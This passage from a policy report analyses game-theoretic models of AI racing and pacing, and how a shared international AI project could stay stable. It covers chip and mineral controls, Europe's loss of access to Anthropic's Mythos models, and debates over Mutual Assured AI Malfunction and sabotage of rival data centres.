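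The cheat gains a head start of (1−g)L before its rival reacts. The rival can never close this gap, because both companies then develop at the same maximum speed. According to the paper's Proposition 4, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing when the hazard is below the lower boundary, and pacing can survive any lag when the hazard is above the upper boundary. Between the two boundaries, pacing can survive lags up to a maximum length. Racing remains a possible outcome whatever the lag.

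Fudenberg and Koh give the formula but not the following numbers, which apply it to an invented case. As before, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, and the discount rate r is 3. The hazard is a constant h at any distance above the threshold. Pacing is then worth

P = 1/(r − g(α−β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4,

which means 0.4 times what the company would earn in one unit of time at its current rate of profit. Racing in secret is worth

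B(L) = 1/ρ − (1/ρ − 1/δ)e^(−ρL),

where ρ = r − α + βg + h = 1.5 + h, and δ = r − α + β + h = 2 + h. If the rival notices immediately, L is zero and racing is worth 1/δ. If the rival never notices, racing is worth 1/ρ. A longer lag moves the value from the lower figure towards the higher one, and pacing survives as long as B(L) is no greater than 0.4.

When h is 0.75, for example, 1/ρ is 0.444 and 1/δ is 0.364. B(L) reaches 0.4 when e^(−2.25L) is 0.55, which gives a lag of about 0.27. The same calculation for a lower and a higher hazard gives:

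| Hazard (h) | Racing, noticed immediately | Racing, never noticed | Longest lag that sustains pacing | The same lag if one unit is ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 | 11 months |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 | 2.7 years |
| 0.90 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 | 6.1 years |

The last column is there because a unit of time in the model has no fixed length. If a unit is ten years, the companies discount the future at 30% a year and the hazard is between 6% and 9% a year. Those rates are invented, so the lags should not be used as targets for inspectors.

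The direction of the result is more informative. When the shared danger is greater, detection can be slower without making cheating worthwhile, because the cheat is exposed to the disaster too. A higher hazard shortens the time it can expect to enjoy its lead, so it needs a larger lead to benefit from cheating, and a larger lead takes longer to build. At a hazard of 0.6, cheating becomes worthwhile once the head start keeps the cheat's profits about 4% higher than in an even race. At 0.9, they would have to be 36% higher. At a hazard of 1, racing is worth only 0.4 even if nobody ever notices, so there is nothing to gain by hiding it.

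An open breakthrough is a harder test in this model. Suppose both companies are pacing at the safety threshold when one openly jumps ahead. It can pause while its rival catches up and the threshold rises to their level, or it can race on and keep its lead. With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.75, it pauses only if the jump is smaller than about 0.03, which is about three and a half months of development at full speed if one unit is ten years. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit is about five months.

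These limits are much tighter than the ones for hidden cheating, because a company that is pacing can avoid the hazard by not cheating, while one that has already jumped is exposed whether or not it pauses and would also lose its lead by pausing. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model behaves this way in general, waiting if the safety threshold is close behind and racing on permanently if it is too far back.

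A real developer might be able to shelve its new system until safety research caught up, an option the model doesn't include. If shelving removed most of the danger, the leader would have more reason to wait. A shared project would therefore benefit from being able to store a new system securely and from letting the leader keep some credit for it in the meantime.

### From two companies to a shared project

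The model can apply to a shared project if keeping to the project's limits counts as pacing and breakout counts as racing. Its result on detection should carry over fairly well. A member tempted to leave would weigh its share of the joint benefits against the head start it could build before the others responded. Anything that shortened their response time, such as evaluators working inside each developer, would make leaving less tempting.

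Joint ownership would make β smaller if members shared the profits, because a follower would then lose less when the leader advanced. The gap between the two boundaries is (1−g)β, so the middle region, where the outcome depends on what members expect of one another, would shrink. If β fell to zero, that region would disappear, and whatever was best for both members together would also be best for each of them.

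But sharing would also raise the lower boundary, because members that all profit from progress have more to gain by speeding up together. If sharing halved β in the example, the lower boundary would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and a project facing a hazard of 0.6 would race where it might previously have paced. Sharing gains might therefore make a project more united but less careful. Profits are also easier to share than power, and a government that received half of the revenue would still worry if its partner controlled the system.

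Governments have interests that the model leaves out. The companies in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies also took account of the losses to society. Governments should care more than companies about the deaths of their citizens. But they might also value a decisive strategic advantage far more than a company values a larger market share, and the model doesn't include a prize like that.

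### Can members trust one another to stop?

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, is less reassuring about monitoring. It begins with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

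In this model, a company that stops developing the technology can never start again. The danger comes from development, so it ends once both companies have stopped. Each company learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to notice that it has stopped and respond in time.

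The paper then makes each company unsure whether the other is a type that never stops. In a shared project, that type could be a government that thinks the danger is imaginary. When trust is very low, neither company ever stops. When trust is intermediate, both may stop on an agreed date or race until disaster. When trust is high, endless racing becomes unlikely.

At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can make companies less likely to stop. If a company would learn only slowly that its rival has stopped, it gains little by waiting for proof instead of stopping on the agreed date. Faster detection makes waiting more tempting, and if both companies wait, neither stops. In one of the paper's examples, each company puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at only about 8%. They can still stop together if the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 units of time.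 If it is between about 0.6 and 2.3, neither stops and the race ends in ruin. If it is shorter than about 0.6, one company can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a shorter lag never makes restraint harder to sustain. The two results are compatible because the companies in this paper do not doubt each other's rationality and can resume development if the other cheats. A shared project might avoid the problem by letting members restart after a pause and by specifying who stops first, so no member has to wait for proof.

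*Racing to Ruin* also describes a case in which greater danger encourages racing. If existing technology creates a permanent risk, stopping doesn't remove it. Companies that expect to be wiped out anyway have little to lose from a bit more risk, so their choice depends on how fast the risk grows with further development. A frightened government might reason the same way, so making members more afraid won't necessarily make them more cautious. They also have to believe that restraint would reduce the danger.

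Other economists study what developers do about safety while they race. According to Fudenberg and Koh, work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) examines how uncertainty about rivals' differing capabilities affects investment in safety. They say that in a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, developers choose once, at the start, how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and that market structure affects the choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety improves at a fixed rate whatever the companies do, so neither can cut back on safety. A member that left a real project might both develop faster and test less.

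### Where the assumptions could fail

The companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* agree on the size of the hazard, but members of a shared project probably wouldn't. Suppose the leader in the worked example put the hazard at 0.4 and its partner put it at 0.75. The partner would see good reason for both to pace. The leader would want to race even if the partner could detect the racing immediately, because 0.4 is below the lower boundary.

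A breakthrough could widen such a disagreement. The leader knows its system best and may have good evidence that the system is safe, but also has the most to gain from believing so. Its partners would struggle to tell an honest assessment from an excuse to leave. In a project with many members, the average view of the danger would matter less than the view of whichever member was ahead.

The model also has only two players. If a third developer outside the project were ahead and racing, it would set the hazard for everyone, and the members couldn't reduce it by holding back. More hopefully, *Racing to Ruin* finds that its limit on how far companies push the technology can also apply to larger groups if each company sees immediately when another stops. That requires outsiders to be visible too, and to want to stop once the others have.

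Neither model includes sabotage, so the only punishment for cheating is a race. Harsher consequences would make slower detection tolerable. If a member caught cheating lost all its future profits, the longest tolerable detection lag at a hazard of 0.75 would rise from 0.27 to about 1. But the followers might impose the same punishment on a leader that had done nothing wrong.

For a sudden breakthrough, the most important assumption may be that both companies have the same fixed maximum speed. A cheating company that used AI to speed up its own research could exceed that maximum. At twice the normal maximum, it would gain a head start of 1.5L instead of 0.5L in the same period of concealment. The lags in the table would then be too generous, because a detection system that was fast enough when the members signed the agreement could be too slow by the time one of them had a reason to break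 it.

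## How could the others contain or pressure the leader without force?

The other members can try to slow the leader down, or make leaving the project less attractive, by withholding chips, minerals or access to their markets. They can also try to catch up by pooling resources, hiring the leader's staff, stealing its secrets or bargaining for its model. Most of these measures take months or years to have much effect. If a breakout takes nine months and the others notice after five, as in the earlier example, they have four months left to act. The table compares rough estimates of how long each measure takes with that deadline.

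| Instrument | Who holds it | Time to take effect | Within four months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | United States, Taiwan | Many months | Rarely |
| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands, Japan, United States | A year or more | No |
| Rented computing power | Host states, cloud companies | Days to months | Yes, if the leader depends on it |
| Minerals | Mainly China | Weeks as a threat, longer as a shortage | As a threat |
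| Energy and data-centre sites | Host states | Immediate for existing sites, years for new ones | Only for sites abroad |
| Sanctions and market access | Large economies | Months | As a threat |
| Counter-coalition | Followers acting together | A year or more | No |
| Recruiting staff | Any rich follower | Months | Rarely |
| Espionage | States with capable spies | Days to years | Possibly |
| Bargaining for access | Followers with something to offer | Weeks to months | Possibly |

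The main evidence is the dispute between the United States and China over chips and minerals. It is an imperfect guide to a quarrel between partners because the two countries are rivals. With its chip controls, the United States, which is ahead in AI, is restricting a follower. China's restrictions on minerals are a closer match because they put pressure on the leader.

### Chip controls from 2022 to late 2026

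The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the rules. In December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the terms that followed in January. The Commerce Department would review each application individually instead of presuming refusal. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers for domestic use, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States and incur a 25% tariff before going on to China.

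Chip deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). By then Beijing was an obstacle too. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that it withheld approval for large-scale imports to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong, while several of China's largest internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia announced, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China.

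A day earlier, the Commerce Department had acted against a much larger loophole. Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips could still rent them in foreign data centres, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, roughly a fifteenth of what the countries behind EFAI plan to give their laboratory. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

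Washington took four years to act on the rental gap. Even an instant embargo on new chips would do little against a short breakout, because the leader would keep the chips it has. If its compute would otherwise double in a year, an embargo that began five months into a nine-month breakout would cut the total computing done during the breakout by only about 6%. An embargo from the first day would cut it by only about 24%. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment would take even longer to work, since existing factories would go on producing chips. But the owner of rented computing power can switch it off, so a leader that rented a third of its compute could lose that third overnight.

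### Did the controls work?

The American officials and analysts who favour strict controls want to deny Chinese developers computing power and preserve the US lead. They can point to Chinese companies' dependence on chips they don't own or can't legally buy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that renting abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If the new rule closed both routes completely and China's compute would otherwise double every year, the loss would set the country back eight or nine months. That is an upper limit, because enforcement will be imperfect and domestic chips could fill some of the gap.

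Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued for years that the controls would help his Chinese competitors. In April he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but events in China partly support his argument. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that domestic chips were coming to dominate the market there by August. Beijing was also turning away foreign chips while its companies were short of computing power, which suggests that it now values independence more than a quick gain in capability.

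China wanted its own chip industry long before the US imposed chip export controls in 2022, and had set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014. The controls probably strengthened that motive and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who had little choice but to buy from them.

In tests, Chinese models trailed the leader by about seven months on average through 2025, after three years of chip export controls, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. The gap appeared to narrow in mid-2026, but the relaxed policy on H200s can't be the reason, because almost none of those chips had arrived. The controls may well have slowed China's developers, but they did not stop them from staying within a year of the leader. The danger for a shared project is a speed-up that makes a lag of several months decisive, and controls like these would have to be in place long before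 it began.

### China's answer: minerals

China supplies minerals that American industry struggles to get elsewhere. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology and equipment, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing added export controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, during a tariff dispute, and broadened them in October.

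Trump and Xi reached a truce before the end of October. In November, China suspended many of the measures for a year, and in December, Trump approved H200 sales. This order of events suggests that a follower can extract concessions from a leader within weeks. But the truce also covered tariffs, and Nvidia had been lobbying for the chip sales for months, so the minerals alone don't explain the concessions.

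A shortage of rare earths would put pressure on the leader through its manufacturers, who would face losses and urge their government to make a deal. It would not shut down a data centre that already had its chips. A government that thought it was nine months from a decisive strategic advantage might decide to accept those losses.

China has since kept much of this leverage in reserve. In November 2026 it extended the suspensions by only two months, into January 2027, and kept its ban on supplying the American military. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that restoring the rare-earth controls would wreck the truce, and that China badly needs to stop further American export controls. Rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to Head Topics'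 *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. Like chip controls, mineral controls also give the other side a reason to find new suppliers, and American officials are already urging other countries to do so.

### Sites, sanctions and markets

A state that hosts the leader's data centres could cut their power in minutes. This would have little effect on the United States, which has most of its compute at home, but a large effect on a leader whose project had spread its data centres among the members. Refusing permission for new sites would put pressure on the leader much more slowly, because it can build elsewhere.

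Sanctions and tariffs are quick to announce but usually take months to hurt, and the threat may be more useful than the penalty. Washington recently proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it could double the rate if trade talks collapsed, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Third countries may also come under pressure to take sides. The Commerce Department says it may impose import restrictions or a lower export-control status on countries whose governments tolerate evasion of the chip rules, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Followers trying to isolate a leader would need similar measures to keep their own side together, because each could gain from a separate deal with the leader.

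### Catching up by other means

Hiring the leader's researchers gives a follower their knowledge of methods and of what has failed. But it doesn't provide chips, and the new staff need months to settle in and repeat the work. Espionage could be much faster if it captured the model's weights, but the theft may fail, and the leader will keep improving its own version. A follower caught stealing may also be punished. The US Treasury has sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets; China's Commerce Ministry says the accusation has no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. If a member of a shared project were caught spying, the leader would also have a good excuse to leave.

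Forming a counter-coalition is the slowest option because its members have to agree on money, sites and control before they can train anything, and by then the leader will have advanced further. Europe had reason to consider this option in 2026, when it abruptly lost access to two American models.

### When Europe lost access to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could outperform most people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It gave access to a limited group of mostly American organisations. A month later, European regulators and banks still could not test the model themselves. The European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times and pointed out that it could demand access from August under new powers in the EU's AI Act, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos*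 (2026).

Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic told the European Commission it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, so the EU had to negotiate with the US government as well. In the meantime, the EU had obtained a competing model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, from OpenAI. A single shared project would remove that alternative.

At the start of June, Anthropic gave access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 12 June, citing national security, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell users apart by nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that the company said the order covered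 even its own foreign employees. A similar order against a shared project could lock the members' scientists out of a system they had helped to build.

The Commission's public response was mild, saying that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said she had raised the ban with the Trump administration, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026). About two weeks after the order, Washington allowed certain American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. ENISA got the model in September, three months after its release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). A three-month wait is tolerable at today's pace of progress, but if AI were advancing five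 times as fast, the same wait would amount to fifteen months of progress at today's pace.

European researchers disagreed about what to do next. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't build a competitor to Mythos and should secure access through contracts, tied to data-centre investments and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says Europe lacks the large data centres and power generation that a competitor would need. Röttger's plan looks more realistic for an emergency, since EFAI, the closest thing to a European counter-coalition, won't begin work until almost a year after the shutdown.

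The episode is weak evidence about a shared project because it involved one company and one bloc, no treaty promised the Europeans anything, and the US government's stated concern was security. Even less is publicly known about how foreign governments reacted to OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra. The episode does show that a government can cut off its allies overnight, and that they may respond with diplomacy and long-term plans rather than retaliation. The worldwide shutdown also hurt Anthropic's American customers, which gave Washington a reason to relent. If developers learn to check users' nationality, the next cut-off could be more selective and would harm the leader less.

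### Pressure that holds the leader in, and pressure that drives it out

The others' leverage depends heavily on which country pulls ahead. If the United States led, its weak points would be abroad. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's H200, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both governments could in theory do serious damage, but they rely on the United States for their defence, and the damage would take many months to reach American data centres. Threats to restrict access to the European market or Chinese minerals would be more usable.

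A European or Asian leader would be much more exposed. Washington could stop its chip deliveries, shut it out of American cloud services and withdraw the models its researchers use every day. Friendly governments might not be exempt, since the November rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Washington would have less leverage over China, which has already lost legal access to the best American chips.

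Pressure can keep a leader in only if leaving would make it worse off than staying. In the earlier example, a leader could take 90 a year by leaving but only 50 by staying, so its partners would need to impose a penalty of at least 40 a year if it left. If they become nervous and withhold chips worth 20 a year while it is still a member, staying is worth only 30, and the total penalty for leaving, including the loss of those chips, has to rise to 60. Punishing a member on suspicion can therefore push it out. A penalty that continues after the leader has returned to the rules can also keep it out, because it then gains nothing by coming back.

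A leader that expects its partners to cut it off next year has a reason to stockpile chips now and leave the project before the partners are ready. It may also accept slower progress to become harder to cut off later, as Beijing seems to have done when it left the H200s in Hong Kong.

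## Would rivals sabotage or attack?

A follower that can't slow the leader in time by withholding chips or minerals could try to damage its AI project directly, by corrupting a training run or bombing a data centre. Some analysts believe the threat of such attacks would deter anyone from rushing for dominance, while others expect the threat to fail or to start a war. No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's data centres to hold back its AI, so the arguments rest on deterrence theory, a few war games and the history of attacks on nuclear programmes.

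### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of the idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It couldn't rely on the rival's assurances, and it would also suffer if the rival lost control of its AI. It would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance, and if every side expected this, none would make such a bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

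In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that sabotage is feasible today. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The threatened measures escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres or their power supply, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that rivals should escalate slowly because the target may back down and a mild measure may be enough.

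Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* points out that MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. States might sabotage one another whatever anybody advises, but Hendrycks and his co-authors think governments could make the situation more stable. Governments would tell each other which developments they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would also accept inspections, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival could reach them only with missiles. Delaney adds that attacks on data centres would kill fewer people if the data centres were in remote places.

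### How this differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. In nuclear deterrence, each side keeps enough weapons safe from a first strike to devastate the attacker afterwards. The threat is to retaliate after an attack, and it leaves the rival free to keep its weapons and build more. MAIM is supposed to prevent a rival from gaining the capability at all. A government would sabotage a rival's project when it judged that the project was getting too close to success.

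Hendrycks and Khoja therefore say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on the target knowing who attacked it. A ruined training run delays the target just as long whoever is responsible. But unlike a nuclear threat, which succeeds if nobody ever carries it out, sabotage may have to be repeated again and again, each time based on a guess about a secret, unfinished project.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which is a threat to make an action fail, from deterrence by punishment, which is a threat to make the culprit regret it. MAIM's advocates sometimes blur the two. Their TIME article for a general audience, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, warns that a destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation". Abecassis thinks denial is likely to slide into punishment because sabotage usually only delays a project, and the prospect of a delay won't deter a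 state that hopes to dominate the world.

In the earlier example, the leader gets 50 a year by staying in a shared project and 90 by leaving. If a failed breakout left it with nothing, sabotage would deter it as long as the breakout's chance of success stayed below 50/90, or about 56%. If a decisive strategic advantage were worth 900 a year, that chance would have to stay below 6%, which few saboteurs could promise. If the leader could return to its old share after failing, sabotage alone wouldn't deter it, since it would lose nothing by trying.

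Iskander Rehman and two other RAND analysts made a related objection to MAIM, that halting a programme leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pressing on also hurts the state, because it has to spend heavily on protection, which slows its research, and it reveals its intentions, so other states can justify stronger measures. This reply would be more convincing for a shared project if a member that broke out couldn't simply rejoin.

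### Three conditions, and what a breakthrough does to them

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, analyse a similar situation, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They also work at MIRI, which wants an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI and regards a world of mutual sabotage as unacceptably dangerous. In their view, its stability depends mainly on whether states can see one another's progress, whether they can sabotage it, and how long a breakout takes. The threat works only if

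detection lag + time to decide and act < breakout time.

Suppose again that a breakout takes nine months and that the others notice after five. If they need two more months to agree on an attack and carry it out, they finish with two months to spare. If a breakthrough cuts the breakout to six months, the attack comes a month too late.

States can monitor each other's progress fairly well while it depends on training runs that use many thousands of advanced chips, because they can look for the chips and the buildings that house them. A breakthrough might need far fewer chips, and satellite images would not distinguish a new training method from ordinary work. Barnett and Scher warn that foreign governments might get no advance notice if developers could gain a dangerous capability by giving an existing model a small amount of further training.

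Sabotage also depends on preparation. Governments are slow, and may not have suitable methods ready when they suddenly need them. The target also learns to defend itself from each method they use, so Barnett and Scher ask whether governments might eventually run out of methods. A breakthrough could make that happen sooner if the new system were good at securing networks. Once training is over, attacking the data centre that produced the model may achieve little, because the owner can run the model elsewhere.

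Breakout time is the condition that a breakthrough affects most directly. States could lengthen it by dismantling data centres or chip factories, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its parties to scrap warships. But Barnett and Scher think breakout times might be very short even with limited compute if AI could automate AI research. States might then have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones, and a rival would struggle to verify that no copy remained.

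A breakthrough can also strengthen rivals' motive to attack, but they may be least able to stop the leader when they most want to.

### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks's main candidate for a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis objects that this is the latest point at which a state could react. Some analysts think the recursion might finish within days or weeks. Whoever is ahead could also approach it in small steps, with AI doing slightly more of the research each month, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. An earlier line doesn't solve the problem, because a model that a company builds to write better software will probably be better at AI research too.

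Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. If talks fail, a rival can use a minor act of sabotage to warn the leader that it has gone too far.

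Ambiguity probably restrains a cautious government, but a sudden breakthrough leaves little time to signal through minor sabotage. The leader might also mistake such a warning for an accident or the start of a larger attack. A shared project could at least write its thresholds into its founding agreement before anyone is close to reaching them.

### Could an attacker trust its information?

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the three RAND critics, doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad information makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also note that intelligence agencies would readily spy on a rival's AI companies.

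Delaney expects American security to be too weak to stop China from following technical work inside US projects. But he notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Beijing could therefore have good information and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, because it is hard to predict what an unprecedented technology will do, even when you can watch it being developed.

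MAIM's advocates hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to admit inspectors. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line if it needs inspectors to detect that. It would have to threaten something else, such as the rival's ordinary industry, until the rival admitted them. Members of a shared project could avoid such blackmail by agreeing to inspections when they join.

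### Hardened sites and copied weights

The RAND critic also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A leader could make this harder by spreading training over many sites or moving it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's projects are large and exposed, and that protecting them would take so much time and money that the leader might lose its lead. Their answer seems right for a sudden breakthrough next year, but less so for one after a decade of preparation.

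Recent attacks show that data centres are vulnerable. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which monitors the industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*). The strikes knocked out two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirates region. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that the outages affected banking and payments.

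Iran attacked during a war, however, and there is no sign that it was trying to stop an AI project. The Gulf sites were also much closer to their attacker, and probably easier to hit, than data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be. Abecassis reports that in the war games he has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Development slowed on both sides, but even unrestricted cyberattacks and physical strikes never halted it. He admits the sample is small.

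*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better protection could increase the danger. If projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals would lose their less severe options and deterrence would depend on missiles alone. But weak protection would make theft easier. Barnett and Scher say a sabotage regime would require security strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt the project. A developer can't easily build defences that stop one group but not the other.

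Stealing model weights also weakens the case for attacking. A follower that can steal the leader's model may not need to sabotage it, since it could keep up by copying. This would make war less likely, though Delaney doubts that China could stay competitive even with the same models, because it has less compute. If several states hold copies, destroying one state's data centres no longer removes the capability, so the attacker would have to threaten everyone with a copy and enough hardware.

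### Escalation between nuclear powers

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either of them going to war over a rival's ostensibly harmless research, and think politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they don't rule out war. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power, and governments might do so again if a rival were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips, is another likely place for an AI dispute to turn military.

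Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the comparison with peace is misleading because a race to superintelligence would produce the same fears without agreed limits. They also argue that a bid for dominance is aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. Norms could change too, as they did with nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the leading country would have to accept this view while foreign missiles were hitting its territory.

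Fearon's view that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI might reassure the countries trailing the leader. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he adds that nobody could test a disarming first strike in realistic conditions. A nuclear power that believed him would feel safe from invasion even if it fell far behind in AI, so it would have much less reason to attack. But one that wrongly thought its arsenal was in danger might still attack, which fits Karl Mueller's point about leaders' beliefs.

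Delaney estimates the chance of each step in the sequence, given the ones before it, with the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. The last column gives the probable effect of a sudden American breakthrough.

| Step | Delaney's estimate | Effect of a sudden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| China expects superintelligence to end its position as a great power | 70% | More likely if China sees the advance and believes in it |
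| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | Stronger motive, but less time to prepare |
| The United States backs down | 60% | Less likely, because the prize is closer |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM will restrain development. The same figures imply a 42% chance that China carries out damaging attacks, and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and some of his definitions are debatable. Still, they show that anyone who relies on the threat must also accept a substantial risk that it fails violently.

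Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) is more dismissive, using MAIM as an example of the hype around military AI. Still, attack is now part of mainstream policy debate in Washington. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a prominent American think tank, examines how AGI might affect competition with China. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents and hazards, records the suggestion that the United States might strike Chinese data centres to prevent China from reaching AGI first, and says critics called it reckless. Chinese planners read such publications, even though a think tank doesn't speak for the government.

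### What states did about nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) assembled a dataset of cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It found that states were more likely to do so when the two had fought each other before, when the state building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The threat that the would-be attacker perceived therefore mattered, as well as the technology itself.

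By this standard, members of an alliance have little to fear from one another, while the United States and China have a good deal to fear from each other. But the statistics are a limited guide to AI because there are few cases, the dataset combines plans with actual attacks, and many of the attacks took place during wars. For example, the Allies were already bombing German cities when they sabotaged Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War.

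#### China, 1963–64

The United States considered stopping China's nuclear programme in peacetime. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. President Kennedy saw a Chinese bomb as a grave danger, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest.

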